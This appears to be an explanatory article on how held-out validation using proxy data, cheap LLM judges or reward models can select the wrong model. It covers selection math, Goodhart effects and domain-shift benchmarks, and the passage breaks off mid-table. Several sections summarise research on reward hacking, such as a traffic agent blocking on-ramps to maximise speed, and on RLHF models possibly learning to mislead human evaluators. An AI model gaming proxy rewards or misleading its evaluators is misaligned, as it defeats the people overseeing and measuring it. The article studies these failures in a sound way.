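# When held-out validation on proxy data selects the wrong model for the true objective

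## Choosing a model on held-out data, and how the data can stand for the wrong goal

In machine learning, model selection means choosing one trained model out of several. Developers usually try different model sizes and settings and save many versions along the way. The usual way to choose is to score every version on examples not used to train any of them and keep the one with the best score.

Developers divide their data into three parts. A program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples in the training set. Developers then compare versions of the model on the validation set, which is not used for fitting. Finally, they score the chosen model on the test set, which is used for neither fitting nor comparison. The version with the highest validation score has usually had some luck, so the best of fifty scores tends to overstate how good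 that model is. The test set gives a fairer figure because its cases played no part in the choice.

The versions differ partly in their hyperparameters, settings the developer fixes before training, such as the size of the model or how far each update moves the parameters. They also differ in how long they have trained. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, and later checkpoints are not always better, because a model that trains for too long starts to fit accidental patterns in its training examples and does worse on new ones. The standard remedy is early stopping, in which the developer ends training, or goes back to an earlier checkpoint, when the validation score stops improving. Below, "candidate" means any model, checkpoint or setting the developer is choosing among.

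A held-out score deserves some trust because no candidate can have memorised the answers. If the validation cases are also a random sample of the cases the deployed model will handle, and the scoring measures the true objective, then a candidate's score differs from its real success rate only by sampling error. This error shrinks as the validation set grows. A score can easily be off by 8 or 10 percentage points with 100 cases, and by about one with 10,000.

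Both of those conditions can fail. The true objective is what the developer wants from the deployed model, whether or not it is easy to measure. A proxy validation set is held-out data whose inputs, labels or metric stand in for the true objective.

### Four ways a validation set becomes a proxy

The inputs may come from a different population than the one the model will serve. Chatbot developers often look for misbehaviour with deliberately difficult prompts that ordinary users seldom send. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compared such prompts with real past conversations, replayed with the new model in place of the old one. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate in actual use later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, close to chance, while the replayed conversations predicted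 it 92% of the time. Predicting the direction of change between an old and a new model means ranking two candidates, so these figures directly measure how well each kind of input ranks models. Replaying conversations needs a lot of real traffic, though. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations.

Validation and test sets can have similar inputs but different reference answers. *What Does LOL Measure?* (2026) examined models that brighten dark photographs, using image collections that pair each dark picture with a well-lit one. In one collection, the test set is the last 100 images by index, and their well-lit versions happen to be darker than those in the training data. As a result, an early checkpoint that still left pictures too dark scored best on the test set, although it scored about 3 decibels below the best checkpoint on validation data (higher means better image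 fidelity). In two runs, choosing the checkpoint on validation instead of test data lowered the test score by 0.92 and 2.03 decibels. In a related collection without that mismatch, the loss was 0.08 to 0.16 decibels. These scores don't show whether people would want the darker pictures.

Expert marking is slower and more expensive than using a language model, so developers often ask a model which answers are correct or which of two is better. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five language models re-judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. They then ranked the nine chatbots by each judge's verdicts and by the human votes. Only the judge varied, but the correlation between its ranking and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

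The metric can also differ from the goal. Developers commonly track validation loss, which depends on how much probability a model gives to the right answer, when they want a high share of right answers. Under cross-entropy, the most common loss, a single case in which the model gives the right class a probability of one in a thousand adds as much to the loss as ten cases at one half. A few very bad predictions can therefore raise the loss while accuracy holds steady or improves.

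In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy this loses. They trained image classifiers, saved every checkpoint, and compared the selected checkpoint's test accuracy with the best in the run. Among models trained with cross-entropy, selecting by validation cross-entropy lost more than 18% of the best accuracy in the worst 5% of runs. Selecting by validation accuracy lost about 2% at the same percentile. The difference was much smaller on tabular data, 12.5% against 10.4%.

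In their results, the goal's own metric was usually best for ranking the checkpoints of a finished run. But when it also determined when to stop training, after 20 passes through the data without improvement, it often did worse than a loss. A plausible reason is that the number of right answers can stay flat for a while even as the model improves.

Finally, the validation set may leave out situations that the deployed model will meet. A set of questions in English can't show which of two models answers better in Portuguese. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed that this problem is common, with examples from medical imaging, genomics, language processing and other fields. The same training procedure can produce many models that have equally strong held-out scores but can behave very differently in use. When validation scores tie,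 they give no basis for choosing the model that will do better in the missing situations. Replayed conversations also have such gaps, and they work least well for models that use tools, because the behaviour then depends on files, network services and other things outside the conversation.

### Two checkpoints and a cheap judge

In an invented example, a developer has two checkpoints, A and B, and wants the one that answers more questions correctly. Out of 100 questions, A gets 80 right and B gets 75. The developer does not know these scores and relies on a cheap automatic judge that passes every right answer. The judge also passes 20% of A's wrong answers and 60% of B's, because B's errors sound confident.

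| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 75 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 25 |
| Wrong answers that the judge passes | 4 | 15 |
| Judge's score | 84 | 90 |

The developer picks B. Selection regret is how far the chosen candidate falls short of the best available one on the true objective. Here the regret is 80 − 75 = 5 points. The calculation does not use the judge's 6-point lead for B.

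The arithmetic is general. If a model answers a share θ of questions correctly, and the judge passes a share s of its right answers and a share f of its wrong ones, then

judge's score = θ × s + (1 − θ) × f.

For A this gives 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.84. The developer chooses the wrong checkpoint because f differs between the two. If the judge had passed 60% of the wrong answers from both, A would have scored 92 and B 90, and the developer would have chosen correctly, even with a more lenient judge. With A at 84, B scores higher than A if the judge passes more than 36% of B's wrong answers.

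A very similar reversal happens with real models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice biology questions with a known answer key. The judge, Mistral Large, was given each model's reasoning but not its final answer. Gemma answered 76.6% of the questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%, but the judge scored Gemma at 69.9% and Qwen at 82.6%. A developer who relied on the judge would have chosen Qwen and lost 4.8 points of accuracy. The 95% interval around the judge's gap lay entirely in Qwen's favor. The mechanism differed from the one in the invented example. The judge passed wrong answers from both models at fairly similar rates, and the reversal came mostly from its passing about 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's.

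There is decent evidence that confident errors can get past human judges. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites a series of earlier studies in which a confident tone raised people's trust even in wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that evaluators' error rate on one question-answering task rose from 42.9% to 58.5% after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. But that result should carry little weight, because a later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found problems in the experimental set-up and could not reproduce the result in the one setting that it re-ran.

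### Why more questions do not help

Collecting more data reduces a score's sampling error, but not its systematic error, which remains however many cases there are. The judge's systematic error is +4 points for A and +15 for B. This 11-point difference is larger than A's true lead of 5 points, so more data won't correct the ranking.

Suppose that the percentages in the example are long-run rates, that each checkpoint answers its own random questions, and that the developer tosses a coin when the two scores tie. The developer then picks B about 73% of the time with 25 questions per checkpoint, about 90% with 100, and over 99% with 400. The developer picks A only when noise hides B's advantage under the judge, so adding questions makes the wrong choice, B, more likely.

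Han and Kim's judges show the same pattern outside a toy example. They took 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear human preference and asked how many verdicts each source needed to reproduce that preference reliably. Human voters needed 100 votes or fewer on every pair. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost judge from OpenAI, failed on 16 of the 23 at every sample size tried. Some of those pairs may have been too close for it to call, but it was right on only 7 of the 14 pairs where it reached a statistically significant conclusion. Two other cheap judges needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, fewer than human voters often needed. A low price therefore doesn't in itself make a judge unreliable, and a judge whose errors fall evenly on all candidates can work better than a noisy crowd of people.

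*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one way the errors become uneven. In a well-known set of chatbot comparisons, one model appeared as the second answer far more often than as the first, and another appeared first far more often than second. If the judge favours one position, the model shown there more often gains an advantage. More comparisons under the same arrangement would repeat that advantage. A statistical correction to the existing comparisons changed the estimates substantially.

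A gold holdout would expose the error in the A and B case. This is a set of cases kept out of training and scored by the true objective, or by the best available judge of it. Here, an expert could mark a sample of both checkpoints' answers. Expert marks have sampling error too, but that error does shrink with more marks. The number needed to reveal A's lead has to be calculated separately.

### Lower scores are harmless if the order survives

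A proxy can select the right model without closely resembling the goal, because the choice depends only on the order of the candidates' scores. If every candidate scores ten points lower in deployment than on validation, the best one on validation is still the best one in deployment.

The classic demonstration uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers compared image classifiers for most of a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 pictures from the same source, using the same labelling procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. Sampling error on a set of this size is only about one point, so the new pictures must have been systematically harder for the models. Yet the models' ranking hardly changed. The model that led on the old pictures, at 82.9%, came third on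 the new ones, but its score and the new leader's both rounded to 72.2%. Choosing by the old set therefore meant giving up less than a tenth of a point of accuracy on the new one. Years of tuning against the old pictures do not seem to have caused the fall either, because models with higher scores on the old set lost less accuracy.

Later researchers extended the finding with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images made to differ from ImageNet in almost everything but size. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the ranking came out the same, according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. *SHELF* (2026) reports a similar but weaker result for 24 models that sort library records by subject, which ranked much the same on an artificial benchmark as on two natural collections. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) concludes more generally that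 ImageNet supports claims about which model is better far more firmly than claims about how often a model will err.

This approach has the best record on single, well-defined tasks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* warns that the stability of model rankings does not carry over to the benchmarks now common for language models, which combine many tasks into one ranking. Adding a few weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the top models.

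Measuring the agreement is safer than assuming it. Rank transfer is the correlation between the candidates' order on the proxy and their order on the true objective. It is 1 when the orders match, around 0 when the proxy carries no information about the true order, and −1 when the proxy reverses it, as the judge does with A and B. Selection regret depends on both rank transfer and how far apart the candidates are.

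Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, measured rank transfer for pools of 48 neural networks on biological prediction tasks. On tasks predicting molecular properties, rank transfer stayed between 0.44 and 0.77, even on splits designed to make deployment unlike validation. On two protein tasks, it was 0.01 and −0.10. They write that a shift like the one in the protein tasks breaks selection "however accurately validation is estimated".

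On one of the protein tasks, validation missed the best network because the developer's validation cases came from the same range of weak protein variants as the training data, while every variant in deployment worked better than the best one in training. The network that validation picked had a mean squared error of 22.92 in deployment, compared with 20.58 for the best of the 48. The best network was four times wider and was trained with about twice the learning rate.

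## The mathematics of choosing by an imperfect score

Choosing by the proxy found a model almost as good as the best candidate on ImageNet, but did no better than chance on the protein tasks. For cases in between, a short calculation estimates how well choosing by the proxy works from the correlation between proxy score and true quality across the candidates, the spread of their true quality, and the number of candidates.

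### The expected gain from taking the top score

Suppose a developer has K candidates whose true quality has standard deviation σ, and the correlation between true quality and proxy score is ρ. Assume that the two are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and expected true quality is a linear function of the proxy score.

Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a candidate's proxy score exceeds the average score. Under the normal assumption, that candidate's expected true quality exceeds the average by ρ × σ × z. The developer picks the candidate with the largest z. If m(K) is the average value of the largest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), then

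expected gain over a random candidate = ρ × σ × m(K).

Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the integral behind m(K):

m(K) = K × ∫ x Φ(x)^(K−1) φ(x) dx.

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of its area to the left of x. The factor K appears because any of the K candidates can come top, and the power K − 1 appears because the other K − 1 must all fall below x. For ten candidates, m is about 1.54. If σ = 2 points, choosing by a perfect score gains 3.1 points on average, and choosing by a score with ρ = 0.5 gains 1.5.

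| Candidates | m(K) | Gain at ρ = 1 | Gain at ρ = 0.5 | Gain at ρ = 0 | Gain at ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 0 | −3.2 |

The expected selection regret is the rest of the possible gain, (1 − ρ) × σ × m(K). At ρ = 0, choosing by the proxy score is no better than choosing at random. Below 0, a larger pool makes the outcome worse, because the top proxy score then tends to belong to a poorer model. The table also shows that a larger pool does little to compensate for a weak score. With ρ = 0.5, a developer needs more than 500 candidates to match the expected gain from ten candidates and a perfect score.

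If the proxy score is true quality plus error, ρ is negative exactly when each point of lost quality across the pool comes with more than one point of extra error on average. Checkpoints A and B in the earlier example fit this pattern, because B is 5 points worse than A but the judge's error raises B's score by 11 points relative to A's.

If the errors are unrelated to true quality, ρ has a simple form:

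ρ = σ / √(σ² + b² + s²),

where b is the spread of the systematic error across candidates and s is the sampling error of each score. A shared error has no spread and costs nothing. Take σ = 2, b = 3 and s = 2, which is about the sampling error from 400 questions at 80% accuracy. Then ρ is 0.49. Unlimited questions would raise it only to 0.55. Removing the systematic error and keeping the 400 questions would raise it to 0.71.

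Real pools follow the main formula only loosely. Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, studied image classifiers that learn from labelled pictures of one kind, such as product photographs, and then adapt to another kind, such as clip art, without labels. They ran six adaptation methods on 21 such transfers, with ten settings per method and 20 saved checkpoints per setting. They then compared 15 ways of choosing among the results without labels for the new pictures. The rank correlation with true accuracy ran from −0.60 to 0.65. (For normal data, rank correlation is nearly the same number as ρ.)

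Accuracy on the original kind of picture had a correlation of 0.50, and the models it selected averaged 65.6% on the new kind, against 69.9% for the best available. The measure with a correlation of −0.60 selected models that averaged 25.9%. These results are consistent with the formula, but a measure with a correlation of 0.35 selected models that averaged 64.3%, while another with 0.58 selected models that averaged 60.8%. This can happen because correlation is calculated over the whole pool, and the developer deploys only the model with the highest score.

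### Why the winning score is too high

The same assumptions show how far to trust the winner's score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, state the formula for a score that equals true quality plus independent error:

expected true quality = average quality + (score − average quality − average error) × V / (V + W),

where V is the variance of true quality (the square of σ) and W is the variance of the error. The fraction is always below 1, so the best estimate of a candidate's quality lies closer to the average than its score does. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

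The proof for normal errors uses the fraction k = V / (V + W), with true quality and the score each measured from its average. True quality minus k times the score is uncorrelated with the score. Because the quantities are jointly normal, this remainder is also independent of the score, so it averages zero at every score, and the expected quality is k times the score. Gao and colleagues also prove that the formula holds approximately for other error distributions, provided the errors stay within a narrow range and true quality is normal.

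Suppose the ten candidates average 75 points, with V = 4 and W = 12. The correlation is again 0.5 and the fraction is 0.25. The top proxy score will average about 81.2, but the true quality of the model with that score will average only about 76.5. This gap of about 4.6 points is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. As Gao and colleagues put it, some of the optimisation goes into selecting for noise.

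The winner's curse makes the announced score too high, but it doesn't make the choice wrong. If every candidate has the same error variance, shrinkage pulls all the scores toward the mean by the same fraction and preserves their order. If the error variances differ, shrinkage can change the order. Suppose one candidate scores 82 on a small test with error variance W = 12, and another scores 79 on a large test with W = 1. Their expected true qualities are 76.8 and 78.2, so the developer should choose the candidate with the lower score.

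### Rare, very large errors

The normal distribution makes extreme errors very rare. Real scoring systems can have bugs and blind spots that produce a few enormous ones.

In an invented example, a score on an open-ended scale is exactly right for 99 candidates in 100. The remaining candidate has a quirk, perhaps in how it formats its answers, that adds between 20 and 100 points to its score. Every amount in that range is equally likely, and the quirk is unrelated to the model's quality. True quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, as before. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.30.

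| Candidates | Gain with a perfect score | Gain predicted from ρ = 0.30 | Actual expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

With ten candidates, the score does far better than the normal formula predicts, because about 90% of such pools contain no affected model and the score then works perfectly. With a thousand, it does far worse than predicted, because nearly every pool has several affected models and the winner is usually the one with the largest bonus. A developer who had found the score excellent on small pools would therefore see it perform much worse than expected in a larger search.

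*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes how the average true value of outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold t changes as t grows without bound. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The result depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential.

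Suppose the error is independent of true value and has a heavy tail, while true value has a sufficiently lighter one. The proof requires a slightly stronger condition than a heavy tail. As selection becomes more extreme, the average true value of the selected outputs then falls back to the average of all outputs, because a very high score is far more likely to come from one large error than from high quality or a moderate amount of both. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential, as with a normal distribution, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected outputs rises without limit.

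Kwa and colleagues extend this to training. Developers who train a language model against a reward model often add a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from the starting model's. When errors are heavy-tailed, some models get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence, yet are no better than the starting model. To construct such a model, Kwa and colleagues move a probability of c/t onto outputs that score above t. As t grows, the probability moved shrinks towards zero, but the average score still rises by about c. The KL divergence also shrinks to zero, because high scores are already fairly common in a heavy tail. The proof shows that such models exist but doesn't show that ordinary training finds them.

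The reward models they tested showed little sign of this problem. When they scored 16,000 outputs of a Llama chat model with Starling 7B, an open reward model, the scores looked roughly normal. A smaller reward model's scores on 30,000 random strings also looked roughly normal, though Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and samples of this size are too small to include the rarest outputs. An automated search for high-scoring inputs also failed to find the extreme rewards that the theorem requires.

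### Errors tied to what training changes

Even when errors have light tails, stronger selection can stop improving true value if the errors depend on that value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in a footnote. True value is standard normal. Outputs within one standard deviation of the average get normal error with variance 4, and all other outputs get none. The errors have light tails, and the score is unbiased because they average zero at every level of true value. Yet nearly all very high scores come from outputs in the middle range, because only those can have errors large enough to produce such scores. The footnote gives the limiting average true value as 0, the overall average, but it works out to 1, because outputs at the upper edge of that range need the smallest errors to reach a very high score. With either limit, stronger selection soon stops raising average true value, whereas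 with independent normal errors it would keep doing so.

Training can create this kind of dependence in a pool that lacked it. In a traffic example from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), a few self-driving cars share simulated roads with human drivers, and the true objective is to keep total commuting time low. Average speed is a reasonable proxy, because in ordinary driving higher speeds go with shorter commutes. A system trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never got anywhere. The true reward, which is higher when commutes are shorter, fell from −2,280 under human-like driving to −57,380.

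They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and insulin dosing, in a small grid world, and in a language model trained against a reward model. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under a base policy (the system's behaviour before optimisation), but maximising the proxy produced a lower true reward than the base policy did. A correlation measured on earlier models is therefore weak evidence about models that have since trained on the proxy. Gao and colleagues also found that, with reward models, the true score eventually fell as the proxy score rose. The shrinkage formula rules this out, so at least one of its assumptions must have failed.

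Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound on how far the correlation can be trusted. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure improvements over that policy in its own standard deviations. Then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The χ² divergence measures how much the new behaviour differs from the old. For each pair of situation and action, we divide its frequency under the new policy by its frequency under the base policy. The divergence is the average of these ratios over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. With r = 0.8, a proxy improvement of 1 and χ² = 1, the true improvement is at least 0.5. With χ² = 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement. The bound does not apply if the new policy does something the base policy never did.

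This suggests penalising departures from the base policy during training. In the traffic simulation, the best true reward across penalty strengths was −1,150, better than human-like driving. But a developer who can't measure the true reward can't use it to choose the penalty strength.

### Low average error and large regret

Developers often report a reward model's average error on held-out answers. This figure can be tiny while the highest-scoring answer is useless.

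Suppose that 99% of a model's answers to a prompt are ordinary ones with a true value of 0.5, and the reward model gives them exactly that score. The other 1% are odd answers with a true value of 0, and the reward model gives them a score of 1. The reward model's mean squared error is 0.01 × 1² = 0.01. The developer uses best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The expected true value of the kept answer is 0.495 for one draw, 0.45 for ten, 0.18 for a hundred and practically zero for a thousand.

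The odd answers can be much rarer than this. If one answer in 10,000 is odd, the mean squared error drops to 0.0001, and a random test of 1,000 answers will contain no odd answer about 90% of the time. A wide enough search will still find one and select it.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how large the regret can get. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on answers from the starting model. Their coverage coefficient, C, is the ratio of an answer's probability under a better policy to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the better policy's answers. C is 1 if the two behave identically, and large if the better policy often gives answers that the starting model rarely gives.

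For C between 16 and the largest value the starting model allows, no selection method can guarantee a regret below ¼ × √(C × ε²). With ε² = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 at C = 16 and 0.5 at C = 400. The same average error can therefore accompany a small loss or a very large one, depending on how far the good answers lie from the data the developer used to measure the error.

The upper bound on regret for best-of-N has two parts. One shrinks as N grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The other grows like √(N × ε²), because more draws are also more likely to include an overrated answer, and this part has a matching lower bound. Even at the best N, worst-case regret shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3). A method that limits how strongly the final choice can favour answers the starting model seldom gives can make regret shrink faster, in proportion to ε.

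Other analyses also find that average error is the wrong measure. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a regret bound for best-of-N that grows with the reward model's largest error. In *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), the guarantee for greedily choosing the highest score depends on how well the data cover all the policies under consideration. A pessimistic rule, which marks down uncertain estimates, needs good coverage only of the best policy. A developer who picks the model with the top validation score is using the greedy rule, so the validation set should cover the behaviour of every candidate, including the bad ones. Otherwise, a bad candidate may win because the validation set missed some of its behaviour.

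In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They show that essentially no proxy is unhackable over the set of all possible policies, including those that choose actions at random, apart from trivial cases such as a constant reward or a proxy equivalent to the true reward. But model selection requires a much weaker guarantee, and even a crude proxy can be good enough for it.

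### Label noise that leaves the order alone

Random mistakes in the validation labels are a case in point. Suppose a task has two classes and someone has flipped 20% of the labels at random, without regard to the input or to any model's answer. A model with true accuracy a now appears correct when it is right and the label is sound, or when it is wrong and the label is wrong too:

measured accuracy = 0.8 × a + 0.2 × (1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6 × a.

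If 20% of binary labels are flipped at random, true accuracies of 90% and 85% become expected scores of 74% and 71%. Both scores are well below the true accuracies, but the better model still ranks first. The order stays the same at any flip rate below 50%. At 50% the labels carry no information, and above 50% the order reverses.

The drawback is that the gap between the two models is 3 points instead of 5, and each score is noisier. If each model answers its own random sample, the developer needs about five times as many cases to tell the models apart equally reliably. Collecting more cases solves this problem, unlike the problem of a biased judge.

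This depends on the labeling mistakes being unrelated to the models' answers. Suppose 10 labels in 100 are wrong, all on sarcastic reviews that the annotators misread. One model gets 90 reviews right, including all the sarcastic ones. Another gets 85 right, making the annotators' mistake on all ten sarcastic reviews and missing five others. Against the faulty labels, the better model scores 80 and the worse one 95. There is half as much label noise as before, yet the better model now trails by 15 points. Whether noisy labels are safe to use therefore depends on which cases are mislabeled as well as how many.

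### Reweighting the validation cases

A validation set with the wrong mixture of cases is sometimes repairable. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the validation data and q(x) its probability in deployment. A model's expected loss in deployment is the sum of q(x) × loss(x) over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives

Σ q(x) × loss(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × loss(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the validation data, with each case weighted by q(x) / p(x). This method, called importance-weighted validation, gives the right answer on average without new labels.

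Suppose 80% of validation questions are short and 20% are long, but in deployment 30% are short and 70% are long. Model D answers 95% of short questions and 60% of long ones correctly, while model E answers 88% and 75%. D scores higher on the validation set, with 88.0% to E's 85.4%. To correct for this, we can weight each validation question by its type's share in deployment divided by its share in validation, which is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 for short questions and 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 for long ones. The weighted scores are 70.5% for D and 78.9% for E, which equal their accuracies in deployment.

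The repair makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted cases dominate the average. A common rule of thumb divides the number of cases by the average squared weight, which is 2.56 here, so 1,000 validation questions give about as much precision as 390 unweighted ones. That divisor is the coverage coefficient of Huang and colleagues, computed for questions instead of answers. In both settings, the old data are less informative about new cases that lie further from them.

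If the validation data contain no long questions, p(x) is zero for them and the weight is undefined. D scores 95 and E scores 88 on the short questions, and reweighting those questions can't show that E is better in deployment. One of the protein tasks had this problem, so reweighting could not have corrected the choice there. The method also assumes that each input has the same right answer in both settings. It can't correct for a judge who prefers confident errors, because the marks for those errors stay wrong at any weight.

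The developer rarely knows p and q and has to estimate their ratio. One way is to train a classifier to tell validation inputs from deployment inputs. With equal numbers of both, the odds it gives for deployment estimate q(x) / p(x). Ericsson and colleagues describe a method of this kind, deep embedded validation, which weights each labelled case by how likely it is to come from deployment. When the two kinds of input hardly overlap, the classifier gives every case a probability close to 0 or 1, and the weights become extreme or useless.

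### The missing number

Theory can show that a ranking must survive a given kind of error, as with random label flips, or that no guarantee is possible, as with low average error. It is much less useful for estimating how often the bad cases occur. Huang and colleagues' lower bounds apply to the worst problem an opponent could construct, and the normal formula gives an average over many pools, so any one pool may turn out better or worse.

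The formula also depends on ρ, which the developer can't estimate from proxy scores alone. Any list of proxy scores is equally consistent with true qualities that rise with the scores and true qualities that fall with them. Estimating ρ requires true scores for some candidates, and a few candidates give only an imprecise estimate. For example, if the correlation between proxy and true scores is 0.5 in a sample of ten models, the 95% interval for ρ under the normal assumption runs from about −0.19 to 0.86.

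## Benchmarks where the test data are known to differ from the validation data

Some benchmarks supply the true scores that a developer normally lacks. Researchers train a large pool of candidates and score each one on both validation data and test data, which differ in a known way. They can then measure rank transfer and regret directly, because they know which candidate does best on the test data.

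### What selection loses when nothing shifts

Model selection can lose some accuracy even when validation and test cases are random samples of the same data. In the checkpoint study by Apicella and colleagues, which had no shift, no validation criterion was best in every setting. Even when checkpoints were chosen by validation accuracy, the worst 5% of runs on the 26 tabular datasets lost at least 10.4% of the best accuracy.

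Part of this loss comes from how it was measured. The smallest dataset has 1,000 cases, which leaves about 100 for each test, and a tabular run produces up to 20,000 checkpoints. The highest test accuracy among so many checkpoints is partly luck, so even an ideal rule would seem to fall short of it. Much of the rest is probably sampling error, since the smallest validation sets have only about 135 cases.

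### A clue that reverses in the hidden domain

Domain generalisation means training a model on data from several sources, or domains, so that it also works on a source it has never seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a test suite for this problem, DomainBed, from seven image collections. The domains in a collection might be photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers hide one domain, train on the others, and do this for each domain in turn. For every training method they try 20 random hyperparameter settings, and they repeat the whole study three times. They then compare three ways of choosing among the resulting models:

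- Training-domain validation holds back 20% of each training domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on those images. It assumes that the hidden domain resembles the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains extra models with the same settings, each without one of the training domains, and tests each on the domain it missed. The setting with the highest average wins, and the researchers retrain it on all the training domains. This assumes that the training and hidden domains come from one larger population of domains.
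- Test-domain validation uses labelled images from the hidden domain, which makes it a gold holdout. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an oracle, because a developer in this situation would not have those labels. They allow it one look per setting, at the final checkpoint only.

The choice of rule matters most on Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits that a model must sort into two classes. Colour predicts the class well within each domain, but in one domain the relation is reversed. The digit's shape is a weaker predictor but works equally well in every domain. Training-domain validation therefore favours models that rely on colour, and those models fail when the hidden domain is the one with the reversed relation.

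One of the methods, invariant risk minimization (IRM), trains a model to use features that relate to the label in the same way in every training domain. In the 2020 version of the study, IRM scored 51.8% on Colored MNIST with training-domain validation and 70.2% with test-domain validation, which uses labels from the hidden domain. In the 2021 conference version, which covers fourteen methods instead of nine and 58,000 trained models, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report 52.0% and 67.7% for IRM, and 51.5% and 57.8% for standard training. IRM's advantage over standard training was therefore about 10 points with test-domain validation and half a point with training-domain validation. A developer with data from only the training domains would have concluded that IRM made almost no difference.

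Leave-one-domain-out validation did even worse, at 40.3% for IRM and 36.7% for standard training, both below the 50% expected from chance. A plausible reason for IRM's result is that Colored MNIST has only three domains. With one hidden for testing and another left out for validation, each extra model trains on a single domain, so there is no second domain for IRM's comparison. Training-domain validation also did better than leave-one-domain-out on average across the seven collections, but that order isn't settled and can reverse with simpler models whose hyperparameters are easier to search thoroughly.

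Test-domain validation improved standard training by an average of only about 2 points across the seven collections, from 66.6% to 68.7%. Nearly all of that gain came from Colored MNIST (6.3 points) and Terra Incognita (6.9 points), which contains photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at different locations. On the other five collections, the change ranged from −0.2 to 1.2 points, so the average is a poor guide to the risk on any one problem. For IRM, test-domain validation selected slightly or clearly worse models on four of the six collections other than Colored MNIST, probably because of chance and the restriction to final checkpoints.

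### An average that hides the group that matters

Even a validation set that contains the right pictures can mislead a developer who averages over them in the wrong way. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) studies tasks where the goal is high worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. In one of these tasks, Waterbirds, a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training pictures appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so the model can often classify the bird by its background. Only 1.2% of the training pictures show waterbirds on land. A standard model classified 97.3% of all test pictures correctly, but only 72.6% of those showing waterbirds on land.

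Liu and colleagues' method first trains a model for a limited time and collects the training pictures it gets wrong, which come disproportionately from the rare groups. It then trains a second model with extra weight on those pictures. The developer has to choose how long to train the first model and how much extra weight to use, and Liu and colleagues made that choice in two ways.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average accuracy | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average accuracy | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
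|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |

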